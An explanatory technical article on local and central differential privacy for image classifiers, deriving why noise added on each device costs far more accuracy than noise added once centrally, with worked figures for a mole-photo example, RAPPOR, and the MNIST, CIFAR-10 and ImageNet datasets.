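# Local and central differential privacy for image data: why noise added before collection costs more accuracy

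## Differential privacy and the two places to add noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. To stay within that limit, someone adds random noise at some point between the data and the published result, in an amount set by a formula. Anyone who sees the result can still learn about the population, but can hardly tell whether a particular record was included or what it contained. The definition does not specify who adds the noise or when, and that choice considerably affects the accuracy of image classifiers.

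Suppose 50,000 people each have a photograph of a mole on their phone, along with a doctor's verdict, and a clinic wants to train a classifier that sorts such photographs into harmless and suspicious. Under central differential privacy (central DP), every phone uploads the photograph and verdict unaltered. The clinic keeps the raw photographs on its own servers, adds noise while training the classifier, and releases only the classifier. The owners have to trust the clinic, and the noise protects them from anyone who later obtains the classifier.

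Under local differential privacy (local DP), the phone runs a random procedure, called a local randomizer, on the photograph or on something computed from it, and sends only the result. The clinic never receives the photographs and has to train on 50,000 noisy reports. If hospitals hold the images, each hospital has already seen its own patients' pictures, but it can still randomize every image before passing it to an outside trainer. The guarantee then holds against the trainer and everyone downstream, though not against the hospital.

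The extra noise protects the data's owners from the collector but reduces accuracy. Ted points out in *Local vs. central differential privacy* that hackers who break into a central collector can leak everything, whereas a local collector could in theory safely publish all the data it received. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google researchers, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) warn that local DP typically causes a severe loss of usefulness. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes adding noise to the inputs as uncommon in the field because it may leave too little to learn from. Local DP has well-known deployments, such as collecting usage statistics from the Chrome browser and Apple's iOS keyboard, but counting how often people do something is much easier than learning to classify pictures.

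The local idea is older. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* that people answering an embarrassing survey question let a spinner decide whether their answer is true. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors defined differential privacy in 2006 with a trusted server in mind; the journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017). *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) compared what can be learned in the centralized and local models, and proved that some tasks need exponentially more data in the local model. Its example is parity, where the label records whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones.

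### The two definitions

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is useless. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" ε-differential privacy.

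The local definition applies to the randomizer R on a single phone. R is ε-locally differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every S,

$$\Pr[R(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(x')\in S].$$

The local inequality can also include a δ on the right-hand side. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues treat local privacy as a special case of ordinary differential privacy, for a dataset of size one in which every possible record is a neighbour of every other. Central privacy requires any given output to be nearly as likely under one dataset as under another that shares 49,999 of its photographs, but local privacy requires the same for two inputs that may have nothing in common. The phone must produce any given report with nearly the same probability from a photograph of a pale freckle as from one of a black melanoma.

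If every phone meets the local definition, anything the clinic computes from the reports also meets the central definition. The reverse is not true, because a central algorithm may use the raw pictures without restriction before it adds noise.

Published ε values for local and central DP can't always be compared directly. Local DP considers replacing one input with another, while much of the central literature considers adding or removing a record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so Ponomareva and colleagues count a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong at the same ε. A central result with ε = 4 for adding or removing a record may therefore guarantee only ε = 8 under the replacement definition that local DP always uses.

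### What a given ε permits

The factor e^ε is a ceiling on how much an output can shift the odds between two hypotheses about one person. Take an attacker who thinks it equally likely that a phone held photograph x or photograph x′, and another who starts out giving x only one chance in a thousand. Bayes' rule then bounds what either can come to believe after seeing the output, for pure ε:

| ε | Largest probability ratio, e^ε | Belief in x, starting from 50% | Belief in x, starting from 0.1% |
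|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | at most 73% | at most 0.27% |
| 8 | about 2,981 | at most 99.97% | at most 75% |
| 20 | about 485 million | practically 100% | at most 99.9998% |

At ε = 1 the attacker learns little. At ε = 8 the bound alone would allow an unlikely guess to become a probable one, and at ε = 20 it rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and a particular algorithm may leak much less than its ε allows, but the bounds still matter because image papers report results at all three levels. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, practitioners usually keep ε below one for simple database statistics but accept ε ≤ 10 in deep learning.

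The allowance δ needs to be very small. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignores the data, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With n records, it would expose δn people on average. The usual advice is therefore to choose δ well below 1/n. For 50,000 photographs, 1/n is 0.00002, so the common choice of δ = 0.00001 is below 1/n by only a factor of two. In practice, the standard noise mechanisms do not fail this completely, because when the bound at ε breaks, a looser bound at a larger ε still holds.

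A differentially private study can still reveal facts that affect its participants. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after researchers learn from a medical database that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the smoker would have faced the same harm without taking part.

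### How much noise, and of what kind

Exact statistics can give a person away even when they cover large groups. Dwork and Roth's example is a pair of counts: how many people in a database carry the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X do. Subtract, and X's status is out. Noise has to blur that difference, so it has to be about as large as the effect one person can have on the answer. That effect is the sensitivity. For a function f that returns a list of numbers,

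$$S_p(f)=\max_{D,\,D'\ \text{neighbours}}\|f(D)-f(D')\|_p ,$$

where p = 1 adds up the absolute changes in all the numbers and p = 2 takes the ordinary straight-line distance. A count has sensitivity 1, because one person can move it by one at most. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity until someone caps the incomes.

The **Laplace mechanism** releases

$$f(D)+(Z_1,\dots,Z_k),\qquad Z_i\sim \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{S_1(f)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

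where Lap(b) is a two-sided exponential distribution with density exp(−|z|/b)/2b and standard deviation √2·b. Moving this curve sideways by S₁ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is all that the definition requires. A clinic that publishes its number of suspicious moles at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, whether it has a hundred patients or a million.

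The **Gaussian mechanism** adds normally distributed noise instead, with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{S_2(f)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the same count at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this gives σ ≈ 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise, so Gaussian noise is less accurate for a single number but more accurate for long lists. If a clinic releases the sum of many images of 784 pixels, each pixel between 0 and 1, one image can change the total by up to 784 in the first measure but only 28 in the second. At the same ε and δ, the standard deviation per pixel is then about 2,200 with Laplace noise and 270 with Gaussian noise. Machine learning therefore mostly uses Gaussian noise, although it cannot achieve δ = 0. The formula above is valid only for ε below 1; researchers use sharper versions for the larger values of ε common in image work.

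A phone can run either mechanism on its own data. The function f then returns the photograph itself, and the sensitivity is the greatest distance between any two photographs a phone might hold.

**Binary randomized response** is the simplest local randomizer and handles one yes-or-no answer. The phone reports the true bit with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and the opposite bit otherwise, so the two probabilities stand in the ratio e^ε exactly. At ε = 1 more than a quarter of the reports are false; at ε = 8 the figure is one in 2,982, and at ε = 20 one in 485 million. No single report means much when p is near one half, but the collector knows p and can correct for it. If a share r of the reports is "yes", the estimate of the true share is

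$$\hat\pi=\frac{r-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

With p = 0.75 (ε ≈ 1.1) and 40% of people reporting "yes", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%. Warner calculated that, for the same p and a group that makes up half the population, about 400 respondents would be needed to match the precision of 100 truthful ones. Warner thought the larger sample could be worthwhile because people often lie when asked outright. A phone reports its data accurately even without the added noise, so an image classifier needs the extra respondents but gets no more truthful data in return.

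### Spending the budget

Most projects release more than one thing about the same people, and the budgets add up. This is composition: if algorithms A₁, …, A_k are (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private, then publishing all their outputs is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i,\qquad \delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i .$$

In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish a study at ε without consulting each other. The ε values add, so a patient of both hospitals has a guarantee of 2ε. In the local model, the sum includes everything one phone sends, so a hundred reports at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 10. For a long series of releases, more careful accounting gives a smaller total in exchange for a slightly larger δ, and training depends on it. When the algorithms work on separate groups of people, the ε values don't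 add, and the overall guarantee is the largest single ε.

Post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is g(A(D)) for any function g that does not use the raw data again. Once the phones have randomized their photographs, the clinic can clean up the reports, train twenty networks on them and post the results online without increasing ε.

### What counts as one record

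Both definitions leave open what counts as a record or an input. The unit of privacy is the piece of data whose change the guarantee hides. For images, it may be a pixel, a block of pixels, a feature computed from the image, a whole image, or everything that one person contributed. Two papers can therefore both report ε = 1 for quite different guarantees.

A privacy guarantee weakens when it is extended to a larger unit. If an algorithm has budget ε for one pixel, changing k pixels one after another multiplies the probability ratio by up to e^ε each time, so the guarantee for all k together is kε. For an image with 784 pixels, ε = 1 per pixel becomes ε = 784 for the whole image, which offers no practical protection. The same arithmetic applies to a person with several photographs. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a limit of 20 examples per person, where training at ε = 2 per example gives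 ε = 40 per person. A whole-image guarantee, which holds when any image replaces any other, is the natural standard for the mole photographs, provided each phone sends only one.

The 784 is a real case. To a computer an image is a vector, a list of d numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, with three numbers per pixel for colour. Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of private classifiers on three public collections, whose images they treat as if they were secret:

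- **MNIST** has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. It is easy, and ordinary networks classify more than 99% of the test images correctly.
- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, which makes d = 3,072.
- **ImageNet**, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, or d = 150,528.

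### Training by gradients

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds in an image, measures how wrong the answer is, and calculates the gradient. The gradient has one entry per parameter, showing how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The computer averages the gradients from a batch of images, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

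The images affect the finished network only through the averaged gradients used in training. If each average is differentially private, composition gives the privacy budget for the whole run, and the finished network has the same guarantee by post-processing. DP-SGD, the standard method under central DP, adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients in each batch. Because a single gradient can be arbitrarily large, the trainer first scales down any that exceed a fixed limit, which is called clipping. If phones send gradients in the local model, each must first add enough noise to hide its own, so the clinic has only noisy gradients to average.

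## Why noise averages out faster when it is added once

The accuracy gap between the local and central models appears even when each phone holds only one bit. Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of its 50,000 photographs are labeled "suspicious". Let x_i be 1 if the photograph on phone i is labeled suspicious and 0 otherwise. The share is π = (x₁ + … + x_n)/n, where n = 50,000.

Under central DP, the clinic holds all the bits and can compute π exactly. Changing one person's bit moves π by 1/n, so the Laplace mechanism adds noise with scale 1/(εn). The standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is

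$$\sigma_{\text{central}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{\varepsilon n}.$$

Under local DP, each phone uses randomized response and reports its true bit with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The random flipping gives each report a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent reports has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. To correct for the false reports, the clinic divides by 2p − 1, which enlarges the noise. At ε = 1 this more than doubles it. Substituting for p gives

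$$\sigma_{\text{local}}=\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{(2p-1)\sqrt n}=\sqrt{\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

At ε = 1 and n = 50,000, the error is about 0.00003 centrally and 0.0043 locally, a factor of about 150. In people, the clinic miscounts the suspicious moles by 1.4 in one case and by 215 in the other. For m phones in the local model to match the central error with n people, the two formulas require

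$$m=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2n^2}{2},$$

which comes to about 1.15 billion phones.

*Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) sketches an alternative in which the phones use Laplace noise too. Each phone adds as much noise to its own bit as the clinic would have added to the whole count. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the total noise is √n times as large as a single draw instead of n times. Dividing by n to get a share leaves an error proportional to 1/√n, against 1/n when the clinic adds noise once. With 50,000 phones, the error is therefore about 224 times as large as the clinic's. Randomized response gives a somewhat smaller error than this at ε = 1.

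With 100 times as many people, the central error therefore falls by a factor of 100, but the local error falls by a factor of only 10. The ratio of local to central error grows with the size of the dataset, and at ε = 1 it is about 770 for 1.28 million records, the size of ImageNet.

### The sample and the population

The factor of 150 applies to the share among these particular 50,000 people. A clinic usually cares more about future patients, and for them even an exact count is only an estimate. If half of all such moles were suspicious, the share in a random sample of 50,000 would typically miss the true rate by √(0.25/50,000), or 0.0022. Central noise of 0.00003 makes no practical difference to that. Local noise of 0.0043 is about twice as large as the sampling error, and the combined variance is

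$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}+\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n},$$

where π now stands for the rate in the population. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the local model needs a fixed multiple of the people rather than a billion of them. At ε = 1 the multiple is 4.7, and the 50,000 noisy reports have an effective sample size of about 10,700. Warner's figure of 400 respondents in place of 100 comes from the same formula with p = 0.75.

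The table gives the errors for 50,000 people at three budgets. The last column assumes a population rate of one half.

| ε | Central error | Local error | Phones needed to match the central error | Effective sample size of 50,000 local reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00028 | 0.045 | 1.25 billion | 125 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0043 | 1.15 billion | 10,700 |
| 8 | 0.0000035 | 0.00008 | 27 million | 49,900 |

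When ε is small, the effective sample size falls with the square of ε. When ε is large, the phones rarely send false answers and the loss nearly vanishes. This is one reason why practical local systems, as Ted notes, often use high values of ε.

People train classifiers to use on future images, so the effective sample size measures the loss better than the factor of 150 does. A clinic could accept an effective sample of 10,700 answers out of 50,000. The loss is much more serious when each report must convey thousands of pixel values under the same privacy budget.

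### Why a cleverer local method does not help

For single bits, neither a better randomizer nor a longer exchange between phone and clinic can improve much on randomized response. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) proves that when each party holds one independent bit, randomized response with a single message per party is exactly optimal, even compared with protocols in which the parties exchange many messages.

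Hsu, Khanna and Roth (2012), in *Distributed Private Heavy Hitters*, give a short argument for why an error of order √n is unavoidable. They study how to find the most common value in a population, and their limit holds even when there are only two possible values. Suppose that each x_i is a fair coin flip and that the clinic has received all the messages. The privacy guarantee keeps the clinic's belief that any given bit is 1 between 1 − p and p, or between 27% and 73% at ε = 1. Because the phones randomized separately, the bits also remain independent given the messages.

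As far as the clinic can tell, the true count is still the sum of 50,000 independent and fairly even coin flips. Such a sum has a standard deviation of at least √(n·p(1 − p)), which is 99 people at ε = 1, and no processing of the messages can remove this uncertainty. Randomized response has a larger error of 215 because its formula works without any assumption about the true share. A clinic that knew beforehand that the bits were fair coin flips could reduce the error to 99.

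The limit does not apply to a central collector, because it sees the raw bits and knows the count before adding noise. A reader of the published count is still unsure of each person's bit, but for that reader the bits are no longer independent, because they must add up to roughly the published number.

Beimel and colleagues had already reached a similar limit by another route, in work first presented in 2008. Their proof compares two populations. In one, every bit is 0. In the other, each phone independently holds a 1 with probability of about 1/(ε√n), which gives about √n/ε ones in total, or 224 among 50,000 phones at ε = 1. The proof then has three steps:

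1. For a single phone, the small chance of holding a 1 changes the probability of any message very little. For ε up to 1, the ratio between the two populations differs from one by at most a small multiple of 1/√n.
2. The phones randomize independently, so the ratio for all the messages together is the product of n such ratios. Its logarithm is a sum of n small terms, some positive and some negative, and partial cancellation keeps the sum bounded by a constant however large n is.
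3. The clinic therefore receives messages that are comparably likely under both populations. Whatever rule it uses to turn messages into an estimate, it has a substantial chance of a large error on at least one of them.

The full proof shrinks the group of ones by a constant factor to make the last step work. For a protocol in which each phone sends one message, the error is then at least of order √n/ε with constant probability. With ℓ rounds of questions and answers, the bound weakens to

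$$\frac{c\,\sqrt n}{\varepsilon\,\ell\sqrt{\log \ell}}$$

for some constant c, so this theorem leaves open whether many rounds might help. The argument of Hsu and colleagues closes that opening, since it holds for any number of rounds. *Differentially Private Aggregation in the Shuffle Model* (2021) credits the limit on local sums jointly to Beimel and colleagues and to Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*. A small δ does not help either: *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (2015) extends the bound to protocols with δ well below 1/n. More recently, *Almost Instance-optimal Clipping for Summation Problems in the Shuffle Model* (2024) still gives √n/ε as the order of the smallest local error for counting bits, against 1/ε centrally.

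These proofs assume that the phones choose their noise independently. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*. In their scheme, the phones secretly agree on related noise values, so that each value hides one person's data but most of the noise cancels in the sum. They prove that the total can come arbitrarily close to the best accuracy of the central model under pure ε-differential privacy. The server must not see the shared randomness, and the phones need a secure way to establish it, which the paper leaves to future work. The √n penalty therefore comes from phones acting independently, and phones that coordinate can avoid it while still adding noise before they send anything.

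### Counting over millions of people

Local collection can still work well if n is large enough, because the error is proportional to 1/√n. Google used it in RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from Chrome users who had agreed to send them. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how the system looked for malicious software that changes people's homepages. The browser converts its homepage address into a row of 128 bits, using two hash functions to choose which bits to set to 1. It applies randomized response to every bit and stores the result permanently. For each day's report, it randomizes the stored bits again and sends the result.

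The stored copy prevents Google from averaging away the noise over many days. One report has ε = 0.53. By the paper's formula, any number of reports about an unchanged homepage has a total ε of about 2. Randomizing the true address afresh every day would reach that total in four days.

About 14 million browsers reported daily. The analysts tested 8,616 candidate homepage addresses and found statistical evidence for fewer than 0.5% of them. Those addresses accounted for about 85% of the homepages in use and included 31 unexpected domains, but the many rare addresses were not detected.

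Erlingsson and colleagues estimate that, at best, the system could detect a homepage used by 0.1% of respondents, or about 14,000 browsers. Their rule of thumb gives a higher threshold. At ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, N reports can reveal at most about √N/10 different items, so an item needs roughly 10√N holders to be detected. For 14 million reports, that is about 37,000 browsers, or 0.27%. By the same rule, detecting an item held by 1% of people takes a million reports, and detecting one held by 0.1% takes 100 million. An item ten times as rare needs a hundred times as many reports, as the 1/√n error suggests.

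The error also grows with the number of possible answers, but slowly. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that when each person sends one message, the worst error among the counts for K possible values is at least of order √(n log K)/ε. For the 8,616 addresses, √(ln K) is only about 3.

With fewer people, much less can be recovered from the data. In a simulation at ε = ln 3, Erlingsson and colleagues tried to recover a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. With 10,000 reports, the estimate was too noisy to show the shape. The shape began to appear at 100,000 reports, and the estimate was close to the true distribution at a million. They also collected the names of running programs from 10,133 Windows computers, about 18 names per machine. From nearly 187,000 reports, they could identify only ten programs, each with an estimated share between 2.5% and 4.5% of the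 reports.

The standard image collections are closer in size to these small trials than to Chrome's user base. By the √N/10 rule, 50,000 reports could reveal about 22 different items, enough to find the ten classes of CIFAR-10 if each phone reported only its label. ImageNet's 1.28 million records could reveal about 113 items, but it has 1,000 classes, each covering roughly 0.1% of the images. RAPPOR at ε = ln 3 could not reliably establish which classes occur, and a classifier also has to learn what they look like. Additional records are also harder to collect for the mole classifier than for Chrome, because each one requires another patient and a doctor's diagnosis, while Chrome's reports come from software that millions of people already run.

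## Why the number of pixels makes local noise worse

Local DP loses far more accuracy when a phone reports a photograph than when it reports a single bit, because under a whole-image guarantee one privacy budget has to cover all d pixel values. This loss is in addition to the √n gap for counts.

### Dividing one budget among the pixels

If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a picture with d pixel values has a sensitivity of d for Laplace noise and √d for Gaussian noise. Each value therefore needs Laplace noise with a scale of d/ε, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to √d/ε. Splitting ε evenly among the pixels gives the same Laplace scale, because each value then has a budget of only ε/d.

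The table shows the noise on a single picture in multiples of the full range from black to white. The figures are for ε just under 1, with δ = 0.00001 for the Gaussian noise.

| Collection | d | Laplace noise per value | Gaussian noise per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1,100 | 136 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4,300 | 270 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 213,000 | 1,900 |

Image files usually store brightness as one of 256 levels, so a phone could apply randomized response to the levels instead. It reports the true level with probability

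$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+255}$$

and each of the 255 wrong levels with probability 1/(e^ε + 255), which keeps the ratio at e^ε. If a single pixel had a budget of ε = 1 to itself, the phone would report its true level 1.05% of the time, against 0.39% for a blind guess. An MNIST picture with ε = 1 for the whole image leaves each pixel 1/784 of that budget, and p falls to 0.3911%, against 0.3906% for guessing. A blind guess gets about three of the 784 pixels right by luck. Randomized response adds one more correct pixel in every 257 pictures or so. To get half the pixels right, the phone would need ε ≈ 5.5 per pixel, or about 4,300 for the picture.

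Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, analyse a better way to report one of many levels. The phone writes the level as a row of 256 bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with probability 1/(1 + e^{ε/2}). The rows for two different levels differ in just two places, so the total budget is still ε. For ε up to 1, they prove that this method's error in estimating how often each level occurs is within a constant factor of the smallest any local method can achieve. However, a phone that reports d pixels this way still has to divide its budget by d.

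### The average of 50,000 pictures

Averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose 50,000 phones each hold one CIFAR-10 picture, and the clinic wants the average picture, with ε just under 1 and δ = 0.00001. The Gaussian formula gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{3072}\cdot\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/0.00001)}}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{55.4\cdot 4.84}{1}\approx 270 .$$

In the local model, every phone adds noise of this size to every pixel value, and averaging 50,000 reports divides it by √50,000, or about 224. The error in each value of the average picture is then about 1.2. If the clinic ignored the reports and guessed mid-grey for every pixel, each value would be off by at most 0.5.

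In the central model, the clinic adds noise of 270 to the sum once, then divides by 50,000. The error is 0.005, a little more than one of the 256 grey levels. To get the same accuracy from local reports, the clinic would need 2.5 billion pictures.

A better local randomizer, described by Duchi and colleagues, cuts the Gaussian error of 1.2 by more than two-thirds and gives a pure guarantee, with δ = 0. The phone first turns its picture into black and white, making each value white with a probability equal to its brightness. It then sends a random black-and-white pattern. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% at ε = 1, it picks the pattern from those that agree with its black-and-white picture in more than half the places, and otherwise from the rest. For a picture with 3,072 values, the pattern agrees with the black-and-white picture in only about 50.3% of places on average. The clinic has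 to magnify the reports about 150 times to correct for this weak agreement. The resulting noise is 75 per value for one report and 0.34 for the average of 50,000, which is still a third of the range from black to white.

The noisy reports are more useful for coarser questions. If the clinic averages all 3,072 values of its noisy Gaussian picture, it gets the collection's overall brightness to within about 0.02, because the errors in different pixels largely cancel. It would get exactly the same accuracy if each phone had used its whole privacy budget to report a single brightness value with the same Gaussian mechanism.

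### How much a report can reveal

These calculations concern particular randomizers. Duchi and colleagues also proved limits that hold for every local randomizer. Take two populations of pictures with distributions P₁ and P₂, and let M₁ and M₂ be the distributions of the reports that phones send from each. Write D(M₁‖M₂) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a report under M₁ and M₂, for reports from M₁. It measures how quickly evidence accumulates in favour of the true population. Then

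$$D(M_1\|M_2)+D(M_2\|M_1)\;\le\;\min\{4,e^{2\varepsilon}\}\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,\|P_1-P_2\|_{\mathrm{TV}}^2 .$$

The last factor is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two populations. It is 1 when the populations have nothing in common, for instance when one contains only black pictures and the other only white ones. The clinic could then identify its population from a single untouched picture. After randomization at ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.0135. Divergence adds up over independent reports, and the clinic needs a total of at least about 1 to be reasonably sure, so it needs roughly a hundred reports. For small ε, n reports are therefore as informative as at most about nε² untouched records, up to a constant factor.

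The dimension enters when the clinic wants to learn many things from the same reports. Imagine pictures with d independent pixels, coded +1 for white and −1 for black, where the average of each pixel is either +τ or −τ. For each pixel, the clinic has to find out which. For this population, a second theorem by Duchi and colleagues limits the total divergence over all the pixels to

$$8\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n\tau^2 .$$

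The total information a report carries about a picture's pixels does not depend on the number of pixels, d. This is because the randomizer can shift the probability of a report only within fixed limits, and a bounded quantity cannot be strongly correlated with thousands of independent pixels. The pixels share the total, so a typical pixel gets 1/d of it. The clinic can then detect a lean in a pixel of about √(d/(nε²)), compared with about √(1/n) from untouched pictures. The effective sample size therefore falls from n to about nε²/d.

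For pictures with a bounded range of brightness, Duchi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the largest error in any pixel of the estimated average. Under local privacy this error is of order √(d log(2d)/(nε²)), compared with √(log(2d)/n) without privacy, so local privacy has roughly the same effect as reducing the number of pictures from n to nε²/d. At ε = 1, that leaves about 77 pictures for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 9 for ImageNet. ImageNet is left with the fewest, although it starts with over 20 times as many pictures as either of the others, because each picture has so many more values.

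These figures leave out constant factors, and including them makes the results worse. For the black-and-white randomizer, the clinic would expect an error of 0.34 in the CIFAR-10 average from about two pictures without added noise, rather than 16, if each pixel were equally likely to be black or white.

*Efficient Estimation of a Gaussian Mean with Local Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Steinberger, 2024) gives the optimal method for estimating an average when each phone holds a single number, the numbers follow a bell curve with known spread, and ε is at most 1.04. Each phone uses randomized response to report only whether its number is above or below a preliminary estimate of the average. By the paper's formula, 50,000 of these reports at ε = 1 estimate the average about as accurately as 6,800 numbers without noise.

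Local DP also removes an advantage that statisticians usually have with high-dimensional data. Suppose the average is known to be zero in all but one place. Without privacy, the error grows only with the logarithm of d, so a few records are enough to find the exception among many candidates. Duchi and colleagues prove that when the phones report in a single round, the squared error is instead of order d log(2d)/(nε²). With ImageNet's n and d and ε = 1, this comes to about 1.5, whereas always answering "zero" gives a squared error of at most 1. They conclude that high-dimensional estimation is "effectively impossible" in this setting.

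### The best randomizer for a vector

Many machine-learning systems scale vectors to a fixed length before averaging them. If that length is 1, the Gaussian noise on the average under central DP has a total length proportional to √d/(εn), so the number of records needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to √d/ε. Under local DP, the noise has a length proportional to √d/(ε√n), so the number needed grows in proportion to d/ε².

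The local figure depends on a good randomizer. Duchi and colleagues show that with independent Laplace noise on every coordinate, the squared error grows with d² instead of d. A better method is PrivUnit, which Bhowmick and colleagues introduced in 2018. Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, describe it as follows:

1. The phone holds a vector v of length 1, which is a point on a d-dimensional sphere. A threshold γ marks off a cap around v, containing all directions whose inner product with v is at least γ.
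2. With probability p, the phone picks a random direction inside the cap. Otherwise it picks one outside.
3. It multiplies the result by a constant chosen so that the average of many reports from v is exactly v.

If q is the share of the sphere outside the cap, the method is ε-locally private as long as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The density of the reports then has one value inside the cap and another outside, and their ratio is at most e^ε. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to v, and the inner product of v with a random direction is typically about 1/√d, or 1/55 for CIFAR-10. As a result, even the best cap at ε = 1 gives reports that point only very slightly towards v on average, so the phone has to stretch each one to about 139 times the length of v to compensate.

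Asi and colleagues prove that PrivUnit with the best p and γ has the smallest possible worst-case squared error among all one-round local protocols whose estimates are correct on average. Their proof simplifies an arbitrary protocol step by step without increasing its error. They first show that the server can take a plain average of the reports. They then make the randomizer treat all directions alike by rotating the input at random and rotating the report back, and they show that all reports can have the same length. This reduces the problem to a linear program. In its solution, the density takes only its highest and lowest permitted values, with the highest on the cap of directions closest to v.

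PrivUnitG, a Gaussian variant from the same paper, has almost the same error and a simpler formula. At ε = 1, the formula gives a squared error of about 6.3·d/n. The next table uses it to show how many pictures, each scaled to length 1, the clinic needs to keep the length of the error in the average to about 0.1 or less. The central column uses Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001.

| Collection | Pictures available | Needed centrally | Needed locally |
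|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 2,700 | 500,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,400 | 1.9 million |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 38,000 | 95 million |

All three collections are large enough for the central model but too small for the local model, MNIST by a factor of 8, CIFAR-10 by 39 and ImageNet by 74.

### Larger budgets

For a single bit, the loss nearly disappears at ε = 8. Vectors improve much more slowly. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, prove that for independent coordinates the effective sample size is at most of order

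$$n\cdot\frac{\min\{\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2,d\}}{d},$$

whatever the value of ε and however many messages the phones and the server exchange. Above ε = 1, the benefit of a larger budget is proportional to ε and no longer to ε². The loss vanishes only when ε is about as large as d, and an ε of 3,072 gives no meaningful protection.

One of their methods helps explain the linear rate. A phone with ε = 8 picks eight coordinates at random and applies randomized response to each with a budget of 1. With 50,000 phones and 3,072 coordinates, only about 130 phones report on each coordinate.

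PrivUnit uses the privacy budget differently but gives nearly the same figure. The table shows the effective sample size implied by the PrivUnitG formula for vectors of length 1 with the greatest possible spread.

| ε | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 570 | 120 | 64 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 450 | 240 |

Even at ε = 20, 50,000 CIFAR-10 vectors are worth only about 450.

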